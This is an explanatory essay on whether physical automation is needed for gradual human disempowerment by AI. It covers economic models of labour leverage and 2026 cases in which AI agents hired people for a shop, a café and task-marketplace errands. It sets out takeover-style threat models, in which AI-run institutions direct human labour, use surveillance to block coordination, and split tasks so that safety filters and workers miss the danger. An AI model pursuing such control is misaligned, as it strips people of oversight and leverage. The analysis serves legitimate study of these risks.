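# Whether robotics and physical automation are required for gradual human disempowerment

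## What gradual disempowerment means and where physical work enters the argument

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work that people used to do. Unlike an AI takeover as commonly feared, it doesn't require any system to rebel or deceive anyone. Companies and governments hand over one task after another because machines are cheaper or better. Even if every machine does what its owner asks, people can still lose the ability to steer the institutions they live under. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard account. A version titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning the same year. By October 2026, CBS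 News had brought the idea to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

Much of the worry concerns cognitive automation, meaning AI that does the thinking, deciding and communicating. Such a system can draft a law or run a payroll, but it cannot pick fruit, unload a ship or guard a checkpoint. Cognitive automation may be enough to disempower people. But people may instead keep their leverage, the ability to change what an institution does by withholding something it needs, until physical automation (robots, driverless vehicles and other machines that do manual work) catches up.

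### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what people want, and apply the term to economies and states as well as to AI. They hold that today's institutions are fairly well aligned and that two kinds of support keep them that way. People steer institutions explicitly by voting, choosing what to buy, boycotting or striking. Institutions also serve people implicitly, because they cannot run without people. This implicit support is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

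In the economy, households influence what firms produce by spending money they earn mainly by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. A person can reliably buy coffee because growers, hauliers and baristas find it worth their while to supply it, and that person has money mainly because he or she also works. If AI does the work, workers no longer receive most of the money, and households have less influence over what firms produce.

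States have depended on people for labour, taxes and military service. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues credit that dependence with much of the spread of public schooling and political rights. A government that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to educate them and give them a say. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, need taxpayers less and so have less reason to do either. A government also cannot badly mistreat the population from which it recruits its soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems could keep in circulation would not face that limit.

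Competition then removes institutions' need for people. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours' problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* describes the likely order of events, which early adopters experience as success. A financial firm adopts AI traders and beats its rivals, who copy it. Politicians win elections with AI advisers. Later, a company's share price falls when its board tries to overrule its AI's strategy, and officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

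Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to correct the economy, or on voters to correct the state, shifts the burden elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. Citizens who once funded the state now live on its payments, which gives the state leverage over them. The arrangement then depends on the state staying benevolent even as its reasons for benevolence weaken.

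### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment from the more severe absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than ever, but lose their share of influence. Output grows, and incomes from capital or public payments may grow with it, while AI systems make a growing share of decisions about investment, law and administration. Elections continue but decide less. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people fed. A state that no longer needed its citizens might treat them as a nuisance to manage.

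David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and a co-author, expects the comfortable form of disempowerment to come first and possibly last a long time. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he put the frightening phase later, after the machine economy has doubled so often that land or power becomes scarce again. He called this "one of the fuzzier parts" of the story and acknowledged that people might go on collecting a small rent forever.

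### Where the argument leaves manual work

Kulveit and colleagues do not say clearly which kind of automation causes disempowerment. They note early on that supply depends on labour "both manual and cognitive". But when they explain why AI differs from the loom or the calculator, they mention only cognitive work, which machines may come to do so well that they perform "virtually any cognitive task more efficiently than humans". The competitive pressures they list are mostly cognitive too, such as faster investment decisions, better supply chains and workers that a firm can copy for the cost of computing power.

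The conclusions of *Gradual Disempowerment* require physical as well as cognitive automation. The paper illustrates what happens to wages with a simplified model in which the fraction of unautomated tasks falls to zero, including physical tasks such as bricklaying. Wages in this model rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the last human tasks do not protect the people who perform them. The model does not distinguish physical tasks from cognitive ones. The section on states also combines the two, describing soldiers who might refuse orders being replaced by mass surveillance, which is largely cognitive work, and by "increasingly capable autonomous military units", which must act physically.

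*Gradual Disempowerment* lists three supports of the state, which depend on physical work to different degrees. Tax revenue could shift from wages to AI profits without robots, provided that the profits come from software. Courts and legislatures work in words, so cognitive automation applies to them directly. Security forces also need a physical presence, because AI can predict where a crowd will gather but a person or machine has to go there. A government that had automated its ministries but still relied on human police, lorry drivers and electricians would have removed only part of its need for people. Opinions divide on whether the remaining need gives people any power.

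### The case that people keep leverage until robots arrive

Duvenaud made the best argument for this side, though he draws a gloomy conclusion from it: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He told Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and even needed them to be free to move about so they could get to work. He expects that need to end once AI can do all the producing and all the fighting. But both include a great deal of physical work, so by his reasoning some protection should last as long as people are doing it.

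This protection may be weaker than it sounds, because Duvenaud's sentence describes a limit on how bad people's lives can get, not on how much influence they can lose. An employer who needs workers has a reason to keep them alive and fit, but not necessarily to give them a say in decisions.

Fernando Borretti's essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* supplies the missing step from being needed to having a say. Factory hands can halt production, drivers can halt the whole economy, police can stand aside while a protest brings down a government, and an army can mutiny. In each case people veto the political order by withdrawing their part in it. Borretti puts the conditions into a formula:

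Power ⟺ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

Borretti thinks a group has a say in how its state is run if, and only if, it can coordinate and either can fight or does work that others depend on. In his view, office workers contribute little of either and free-ride on the power of dockers and drivers. He points to France, where services make up about 80% of the economy but workers in the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country. If he is right, AI could take over every desk job in France without removing the source of popular power, which people would lose only when machines also did the physical work and the fighting.

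Borretti is rightly uneasy about this argument. It implies that democracies may survive until machines have replaced the last material worker, so little that happens before then could count against it. Part of it could still be proved wrong if people who met all the formula's conditions turned out to have had no power.

### The case that directing people is enough

On the opposing view, an AI-run institution could get its physical work done through AI-directed labour, in which people take instructions from a machine for a wage. An institution is AI-run if AI systems make most of its decisions, whoever is legally in charge. Few people who do essential work decide what it is for. Dispatchers tell drivers where to go, and officers give soldiers their orders. Whoever controls pay, information, contracts and command already directs the physical work of many people, and does so by thinking and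 communicating.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, discuss an extreme version in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee is far more sceptical about robots than Cotra, but he accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could cheaply do everything people do. He doubts that people would put up with it, and hopes they would not.

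A driver who refuses alone loses a job. Refusal gives workers leverage only if many refuse at once, which requires them to find each other, agree and trust the agreement while watched by an institution that may read their messages. Borretti's formula supports this side of the argument as well as the other. He argues that Soviet citizens, who were literate and did all the work, stayed quiet because surveillance and censorship kept them from coordinating. He expects advanced AI to make it possible to assign a tireless intelligence analyst to every person. By removing the "coordination" in his formula, surveillance would have the same result as robots removing the "work".

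AI-directed labour also does not have to look like servitude. Workers would still be paid and receive their orders from a ministry, and the person giving the orders may believe that he or she is in charge. Cognitive automation would also leave many former office workers looking for manual jobs, which would make any one manual worker easier to replace. This position is weakest on enforcement. As long as human police make the arrests, the institution depends on their obedience, since a surveillance system can detect a mutiny but cannot stop it.

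### Jedlička's objection

Both positions treat resistance mainly as a matter of capacity. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment hardly consider resistance at all. He observes that Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which every feedback loop makes matters worse and people appear as onlookers, and that they dismiss revolution by assuming an AI-equipped security apparatus will hold it off. He thinks history suggests that people would resist. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers struck in 2023, partly over AI. He expects fear of advanced AI to provoke a reaction that could redirect the technology before it matures, and calls such a break a "social singularity".

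The criticism of the 2025 paper is largely fair, because the paper gives revolt only a few sentences. It applies less well to Duvenaud's later account, which includes a conflict that the public loses. In his scenario, 30% or 40% of people have no job and a great deal of time to protest. The state would collapse if it let them agitate as freely as people do now, so it cracks down.

Jedlička does not claim that an uprising would win. He grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacks, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before any revolt. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend the AI industry because their livelihoods depend on it, which suggests that the other side would have willing human workers. He hopes that displaced professionals will organise better than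 weavers did, but Borretti's point about material work applies here, since even a well-organised strike stops nothing if AI already does the strikers' jobs. Jedlička does establish that disempowerment is unlikely to proceed smoothly. Who would prevail depends on what each side can withhold and on whether armed men and women follow orders.

### Robots for what?

"Does disempowerment need robots?" is really three questions, and the answers may differ.

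Relative disempowerment starts when AI systems make the decisions that people used to make about investment, hiring, legislation and public services. In the sequence that 80,000 Hours describes, from the trading firm to the baffled officials, no machine does physical work. Robots therefore seem unnecessary at this stage, and someone who believes that lorry drivers have leverage can accept this without changing their view much.

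Irreversibility is more contentious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. They could remain numerous and prosperous throughout. A general strike or a mutiny would be such a means, so the loss is not yet permanent if workers and soldiers can still organize one. If surveillance or dependence on wages prevents them, the loss could become permanent even while people still do the physical work. Losing skills could also make influence harder to restore. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work that they think AI will soon do. Strikers who won back a ministry might then find nobody able to run it.

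Human extinction would require more physical automation than other forms of disempowerment. An AI economy that killed the people maintaining it would soon stop running, so Cotra regards self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and expand itself without human work, as a likely precondition for AI systems to cause human extinction. But AI's need for human workers gives most people less protection than it gives the species as a whole. Lee guessed that an AI-run society relying on human physical labor would need tens of millions of people, though he was unsure of the figure, and the world has about eight billion. The rest could face absolute disempowerment well before AI becomes self-sufficient.

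### Four questions for every case

No society has yet automated its mental work while keeping its manual workers, so the evidence has to come from partial cases: businesses in which software manages people, and past societies whose rulers depended on workers or soldiers they did not consult. To make these cases comparable, we can ask the same four questions about each. The questions follow Borretti's formula, with one added because Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage wherever an employer has an alternative.

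- Was the work essential? If every podcaster stopped work, Borretti remarks, nothing would happen. The test is how much stops, and how soon.
- Could the workers be replaced? Machines are one kind of substitute. Migrants, conscripts and the unemployed are others, and they have been available for much longer.
- Could they act together? Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were poor, scattered and mostly illiterate, and could seldom use the leverage this gave them.
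- Who controlled armed force? A government with obedient troops can break a strike that has closed every port in the country. If the troops themselves refuse, it may fall even though everyone else has gone to work.

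## What manual work is worth when only thinking is automated

Borretti counts manual work as a source of power because other people depend on it. How much they would depend on it once AI had made thinking cheap is partly an economic question. The simplest approach is to model the economy as having two inputs, thinking (T) and manual work (M), and see what happens to people who supply M when T becomes abundant.

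The value of manual work depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between thinking and manual work, which measures how readily producers replace one with the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to manual work and firms respond by using 2% more thinking per hour of manual work, σ is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, it is 0.5. When σ is above 1, an input that becomes abundant takes a growing share of income, and when σ is below 1, it takes a shrinking share. Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI gives a historical example of each. Farming fits the case below 1, since mechanised farms produce far more food, yet agriculture has shrunk from most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies to 1–2% of US output. Textiles fit the case above 1, since the British textile industry grew when powered looms made cloth cheap.

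### A worked example

The standard formula with a constant elasticity and equal weights is:

Y = (½Tʳ + ½Mʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where r = 1 − 1/σ

Y is total output. T and M both start at 1, so Y is 1. Competing firms pay for each ingredient what its last unit adds to output. At the start this is 0.5 for each, so manual workers receive half of all income. Then AI raises T to 100, and displaced office workers take manual jobs, doubling M to 2.

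With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2TM/(T + M). Output rises to 400/102, or about 3.92. The wage is half the square of output per unit of manual work, or ½ × (3.92/2)² ≈ 1.92. Two units of manual work therefore earn 3.84 out of 3.92, or 98% of income.

With an elasticity of 2, r is ½ and Y = (½√T + ½√M)². Output rises to (5 + 0.707)², or about 32.6. The wage is now half the square root of output per unit of manual work, which is ½ × √(32.6/2), or about 2.02. Manual workers earn 4.04 of the 32.6, or 12%.

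The manual wage roughly quadruples in both economies, and it ends slightly higher in the second, where manual workers' share of income has collapsed. In the first, manual workers receive nearly all the income, so their spending largely determines what firms produce. In the second, 88% of income goes to whoever owns the AI. Unless ownership is widespread, this is relative disempowerment in the economy, and it happens without robots and despite the higher wage.

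Labour's share of income can fall without wages falling in more elaborate models too. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which includes physical capital, finds that more AI lowers labour's share once the elasticity between AI and labour exceeds 1, but lowers the wage only once it exceeds about 3.

The wage gain in the example comes from the abundance of thinking. If AI took over the office jobs but T stayed at 1 while M doubled, the manual wage would fall from 0.5 to 0.22 with the lower elasticity and to 0.43 with the higher one. When the elasticity is 0.5, the wage never passes 2 however large T becomes, and a hundredfold increase in T brings it most of the way to that limit.

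### Adding a machine that does manual work

Suppose a machine can do one unit of manual work at a cost of 1. At first no firm buys it, because people do the same work for 0.5. Once AI has pushed the wage to 1.92, the machine is cheaper than a worker, so every firm wants one. So the higher pay that benefits manual workers also gives firms a reason to replace them.

With an elasticity of 0.5, firms keep adding machines until another unit of manual work adds only 1 to output. Total manual work is then about 41.4, with people supplying 2 and machines the rest, and output is 58.6. People earn 1 per unit because no firm will pay a person more than the machine costs. Their share of income falls from 98% to about 3%, though they still earn twice what they did before AI.

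*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) derives the same rule for firms that employ people alongside machines. A firm will pay a worker at most what it saves on renting machines, so someone who does the work of two machines that rent for $10 an hour can earn at most $20 an hour. This cap holds only when machines are plentiful, so the number of robots matters as well as their cost. If factories could supply only one unit of machine work in the example, the human wage would fall slightly, from 1.92 to 1.89, and the machine's owner could rent it out at nearly the old wage.

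### What economists' models assume about physical work

The published models disagree partly because some don't treat physical work differently from other work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing each requires and assumes that growing computing power automates more of them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any work people do.) Automation lowers wages by squeezing people into fewer tasks, while the accumulation of capital raises wages by making the remaining tasks more valuable. If too few tasks are very complex, the first effect outweighs the second and wages collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), which summarises the scenarios, puts the start of the collapse in year three if full automation takes five years. A plumber and an accountant differ in this model only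 in how much computing it takes to replace them, so the model doesn't show what happens if robots lag far behind software.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that computers will eventually be able to do everything, including physical work, by controlling machinery. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand or become extremely valuable if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. His possible bottlenecks include food, energy, delivery, the upkeep of infrastructure, policing and national security. These are close to Borretti's list of powerful occupations, and Restrepo expects machines to take them over. If only people could supply a bottleneck, its value would rise until automating it was worth almost any amount of computing. Arts and crafts, hospitality and live performance might stay human because the economy can grow without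 more of them.

Wages in Restrepo's economy also settle under the machine cap, at or below the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. Labour's share of income tends to zero because computing keeps growing faster than the population. Total wages still end up no lower than before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they used to, so employers in a competitive market must pay them at least as much as they would make there. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources, such as land or energy. Being outbid for land and energy is one of the routes to absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

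In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) adapts Restrepo's framework by assuming that physical tasks need far more computing power to automate than cognitive ones. In his numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Labour's share of income stays near one half in between because he sets the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1, which keeps shares constant. If some essential physical task can never be automated, people keep a positive share permanently. But the gap of about 80 years depends on his assumption that computing power grows by about 22% a year. If it doubled every six months, by the same calculation AI would take over cognitive work in under 2 years and physical work in about 13.

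The model most similar to the worked example is in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025). It divides the economy into an intelligence sector, which is work that people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgeons and classroom teachers as well as drivers. Workers can move between the two. With an elasticity of 0.6 between the sectors, extra intelligence eventually adds almost nothing to output, which the paper calls saturation. For example, better software can cut waste in a car factory, but the factory still needs steel to build cars.

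In the baseline, with fixed amounts of AI and physical capital, wages rise and then fall as AI takes over more intelligence tasks. They fall because more and more people share the same tools and vehicles. When the amount of AI instead doubles every six months and the intelligence sector takes five years to automate, wages rise and then level off.

The fall in wages in the baseline is weak evidence about what will happen, because Kording and Marinescu say they chose two of the weights to illustrate a path that rises and then falls. When they increase the physical sector's weight from 0.20 to 0.35, wages rise throughout. Their more useful result is a test from a simplified version of the model, in which automation can lower wages only if the share of people working in the physical sector goes up.

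In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat every task as a "weak link" that limits output however well machines do the others. They find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, because people still perform some of the tasks. Those tasks need not be manual. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's conclusion on the ground that people will have to verify what AI agents do. If so, some desk workers could also withhold labor that the economy needs.

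### Which elasticity is realistic

Economists have estimates for several related pairs of inputs, but no direct measurement for thinking and manual work. Kording and Marinescu took their figure of 0.6 from studies of capital and labour in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour the intelligent one. The analogy is loose, since factory workers do both manual and mental work.

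Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates of between 0.4 and 0.7. The evidence from computing is more persuasive. Computing power grew enormously after 2000, yet the share of US business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as we would expect if the elasticity is below 1.

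Barnett's analysis for Epoch AI suggests the opposite. His range runs from 0.5, which he considers too pessimistic, to 10. About a third of US workers moved to remote work in 2020, and output fell by only about 9%, much of which he attributes to people leaving the workforce. He infers that remote work can replace much in-person work. But the jobs that became remote were the easiest to move, and government spending supported output at the time. Nurses, lorry drivers and warehouse staff also kept going to work, so the pandemic doesn't show how an economy would function without them.

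He also uses estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour, which may be as high as 4 after correction for publication bias. But skill is a poor guide to which work would need a robot, since surgeons are highly skilled and work by hand. Korean company data have a similar problem. The economists Aum and Shin found an elasticity of 0.6 between equipment and labour but 1.6 between software and labour. This suggests that software replaces workers, but does not show that it replaces manual workers such as roofers.

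For a very large increase in thinking, an elasticity below 1 seems the better assumption. The first improvements can save a lot of physical work, as when a route planner reduces driving or a video call replaces a flight. Once firms have made these easy savings, they still need people to lay bricks. An elasticity estimated from small changes may therefore be much too high for a hundredfold increase.

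Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, reach a similar view from physics. They argue that physical action and the instructions for it must be complements, because all production requires both. But they also argue that machines and human muscle are substitutes in supplying the physical action, and that people doing physical labour have "long gone the way of horses". An elasticity below 1 makes physical action indispensable, but it protects the people who perform that action only while machines cannot do it at a competitive price.

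### Manual and office pay

Kording and Marinescu report that in 2023 manual occupations had 44% of US jobs but only 30% of earnings. The average manual worker therefore earned about 55% as much as the average worker in other occupations. If AI makes thinking abundant and the elasticity is low, that gap should narrow. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) assume this narrowing in their model and conclude that governments should start taxing AI when office workers begin to consider manual jobs.

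Early hiring evidence did not show such a move. A 2025 study by Hampole and colleagues, which Kording and Marinescu discuss, found that demand fell for jobs exposed to AI but rose for labour overall. Physical occupations such as food preparation made up a smaller share of employment than before, because firms that did not use AI grew more slowly. By Kording and Marinescu's test, wages should rise under those conditions. Wages could still fall later if displaced office workers move into manual jobs faster than AI raises output.

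### Why good pay is not leverage

A wage reflects how much one more worker adds when the others keep working, but workers' collective leverage depends on how much would be lost if they all stopped. The worked example gives both figures.

| Economy | Manual wage | Manual workers' share of income | Output lost if all of them stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0.5, before AI | 0.50 | 50% | 100% |
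| Elasticity 0.5, after AI | 1.92 | 98% | 100% |
| Elasticity 2, before AI | 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| Elasticity 2, after AI | 2.02 | 12% | 23% |
| Elasticity 0.5, after AI, with machines at a cost of 1 | 1.00 | 3% | 3% |

With the lower elasticity, manual workers can halt all production both before and after AI arrives, so their leverage stays the same while their share of income nearly doubles. With the higher elasticity, their pay quadruples, but the damage they can do by stopping work falls by more than two-thirds. Cheap machines remove almost all of their leverage and still leave them with twice their original wage. Because wages rise in every case, a government that tracked only wages would miss any loss of leverage.

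Workers can also have a lot of leverage while earning a small share of income. Information technology earns about 3% of US business income, but switching off every computer would reduce output by far more than 3%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) warns that hackers could do great economic damage by attacking one weak link. A strike by workers who supply such a link would exploit the same dependence. A firm can redesign its production to need fewer drivers over several years, but it can do very little over several days, so the elasticity that matters in a strike is lower than the one that shapes wages.

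Restrepo comes close to this measure of leverage when he writes that today, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse." In the example with the lower elasticity and no machines, losing half the manual workers after AI automates thinking cuts output by half, and losing all of them cuts it to zero. This difference matters because half of those workers used to have office jobs. They have just lost one living and may be reluctant to risk another by striking, and if they keep working, a strike by the rest only halves output. Even a complete stoppage might not win concessions, since employers and rulers have sometimes responded to labour shortages with coercion instead of better terms.

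## AI managers that hire people: a shop, a café and a task marketplace

The two-input model of the economy does not require the employer to be a person. Whoever has money can buy manual work at the going wage. The most direct tests so far of AI-directed labour began in 2026, when a few AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) started buying such work. One agent hired staff for a shop in San Francisco and another for a café in Stockholm. Others ordered errands through a website called RentAHuman.

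### The shop in San Francisco

The start-up Andon Labs gives AI models real businesses to run, hoping to find safety problems before they cause widespread harm. When its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) described this aim, the businesses were vending machines. In spring 2026 it moved on to a shop, Andon Market. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models and works through email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras.

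Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. It could not unlock the door or put a book on a shelf, so it advertised jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants with the camera off. Moneywise reported that Felix Johnson, one of the two people it hired, was wary because of AI scams. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves while Luna handled purchasing, pricing and suppliers.

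According to *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post published under Luna's name, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, from staff schedules to an order of tinned seafood, most of them without human input. Luna consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases, Moneywise reports. Luna's powers therefore resemble a branch manager's more than an owner's.

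The shop has made sales but no profit. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to *TIME* figures cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026). If it keeps losing about $7,800 a month, the remaining money will last another eight months. Luna's choice of stock may have added to the losses, judging by Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). In September the local news site SFGATE found no customers and nothing useful on sale, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

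### The dismissal

In July 2026 Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs announced it in August as the first known case of its kind. The details suggest that Luna was more lax than ruthless as a manager.

Luna had written a staff handbook six days before the hiring. It called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal after further ones. But Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in *The Decoder*. The handbook had dropped out of Luna's limited working memory.

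An Andon Labs employee eventually told Luna to look up its own rules, and Luna proposed a formal warning. Luna settled on dismissal only after the employee replied that earlier warnings had already failed, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also reports. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna did little except agree, since a person had noticed the problem, pointed it to the rule and argued against a milder penalty. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

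One employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that others found working under an AI "nauseating and disgusting". Neither opinion suggests that Luna had much authority over the staff. A manager that cannot walk into the shop to check on staff is easy to ignore unless it keeps careful records, which Luna did not do.

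### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs repeated the experiment in Stockholm, where it leased a space at Norrbackagatan 48 and put an AI agent named Mona in charge of running a café there (lukaspetersson, *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*). Mona runs on Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona posted job listings, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, all without help.

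Mona was worse at catering. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), it ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. After fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". The café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

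The baristas protected the café by doing more than Mona told them to. Most managers rely on this kind of judgement, and trade unions have long exploited this through the work-to-rule, in which employees do only what they are instructed to do. An AI manager with no experience of working in a kitchen is especially vulnerable to this tactic. But the workers' leverage comes from the manager's mistakes, so it should shrink as AI models improve, even if the café needs just as many workers.

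### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets people and programs hire workers by the task. They post a job with a price and pick from the applicants. The site holds the payment in escrow until the worker has finished. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) lists some early tasks, such as checking that a shop address exists, holding up a street sign for a photograph and watering a tree that looks dry.

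*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February. Requesters had posted 99 of them (32.7%) through channels meant for software. This is only a rough guide to how many AI agents were hiring, because a program that operates a web browser looks like a person, and people can also post through the software channels. The busiest account using those channels posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which points to automation.

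Some of the requests read as if they came from an AI agent that needed a person's help in the physical world. One asked for someone to deliver a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another, which drew 31 applications, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell because "I need a body."

Far more people wanted this work than found any. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers. A single listing can ask for hundreds of people, and the 303 tasks had 12,049 places in total, about one for every 45 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share of places filled at 0.8%, although another count in their paper implies about 2.4%. Requesters had marked only 37 tasks as completed, and 35 of those showed no places filled.

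A later audit, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), examined 779 listings from the end of May. The market was more active than before, but requesters had already cancelled 404 of the listings. Two competing sites had only one listing between them.

It is also unclear how much of the work was physical. Requesters had marked more than 90% of the February tasks as suitable for remote work. YeckehZaare's coders, who read each listing in full, found that 48.5% of the May tasks required action in the physical world. The methods are too different to show a trend, but in both months much of the work was online, even though the website promised AI a body.

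### How money takes the place of a body

The shop, the café and the website all turn money into physical action in roughly the same way.

An agent first has to find people to hire. This used to take a recruiter with local contacts, but now anyone who can write an advertisement can do it through a jobs site or a marketplace. The typical task on the marketplace RentAHuman paid $25 per worker.

The agent then divides the work into pieces that a stranger can do from written instructions. A worker can water the tree without knowing why someone wants it watered, or approving of the reason. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that steps which look harmless separately can be dangerous in combination, so a safety filter has to consider them together. Workers deciding whether to refuse a task have the same problem, since each may see only one step. They also may not know whether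 a person or an AI is hiring them, because 300 of the 303 February listings were labelled "human", including every one posted through a software channel.

An AI agent cannot inspect physical work in person, so it pays when workers submit proof. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37.1% of listings asked for a photograph, 30.9% for evidence of the worker's identity and 19.4% for repeated checks. Accounts labelled as agents or bots required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks in 75% of their listings, compared with 55% for accounts labelled human. YeckehZaare treats this difference only as a hypothesis, because the agent listings came from 20 account names.

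Proof that a task was done works best when the result is easy to see. A photograph can show that a tree is wet, but not that an electrician's wiring is safe. Proof also helps only if somebody uses it. Luna had cameras and a written schedule but still missed the pattern of late arrivals.

Finally, an agent can respond to a refusal by hiring someone else. It does not have to persuade or threaten anyone, so this method needs no physical strength. Replacement is harder than the figure of 45 registered workers for each place suggests, because registering costs nothing and few of those people could drive a crane or repair a power line. For skilled work, it depends on how many qualified people live nearby and need money. If most of them refuse together, the pay on offer rises until they accept or the agent runs out of money.

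The workers in these cases could stop the business they worked for, but little else. The shop opened 68 minutes late on one shift when the late employee was working alone, but this would have done little harm to anyone outside it. The attendants and baristas were also replaceable, since they had been hired through an advertisement. They could at least talk to each other, as the Hall of Shame shows, which would have been harder for RentAHuman workers because the tasks were spread over 46 countries. None of these disputes came close to involving armed force, but all of the businesses depended on it indirectly.

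### What a contract rests on

If a supplier takes Luna's money and sends no candles, Andon Labs can sue. If the supplier ignores the judgment, the court can order a bank to hand over the money, which requires only desk work.

Force is needed when somebody defies the paperwork. If the attendants changed the locks and kept the shop, Luna could watch them on camera and cut off their pay, but it could not remove them. Andon Labs would have to go to court, and the court would have to send officers. The officers would go because it is their job, a superior told them to and they expect to be paid. A contract is useful to an institution without a body because people will physically enforce it if necessary.

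That dependence is easy to miss because the police rarely have to act. The attendants do not take the shop because they expect that officers would come. A small police force can therefore protect a very large number of contracts, provided that only a few people break them at any one time. Paying the officers does not by itself guarantee their loyalty, because money buys obedience only while other people accept it and the state can protect it. The historical cases address whether armed people obey when a large part of the public resists.

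Even with a loyal police force, an employer cannot use a labour contract to force people to work. Courts in Britain and the United States generally will not order an unwilling employee to work, though they may award damages, and the employer may stop paying. To compel work, an AI-run institution would need different laws, such as those that tied serfs to an estate.

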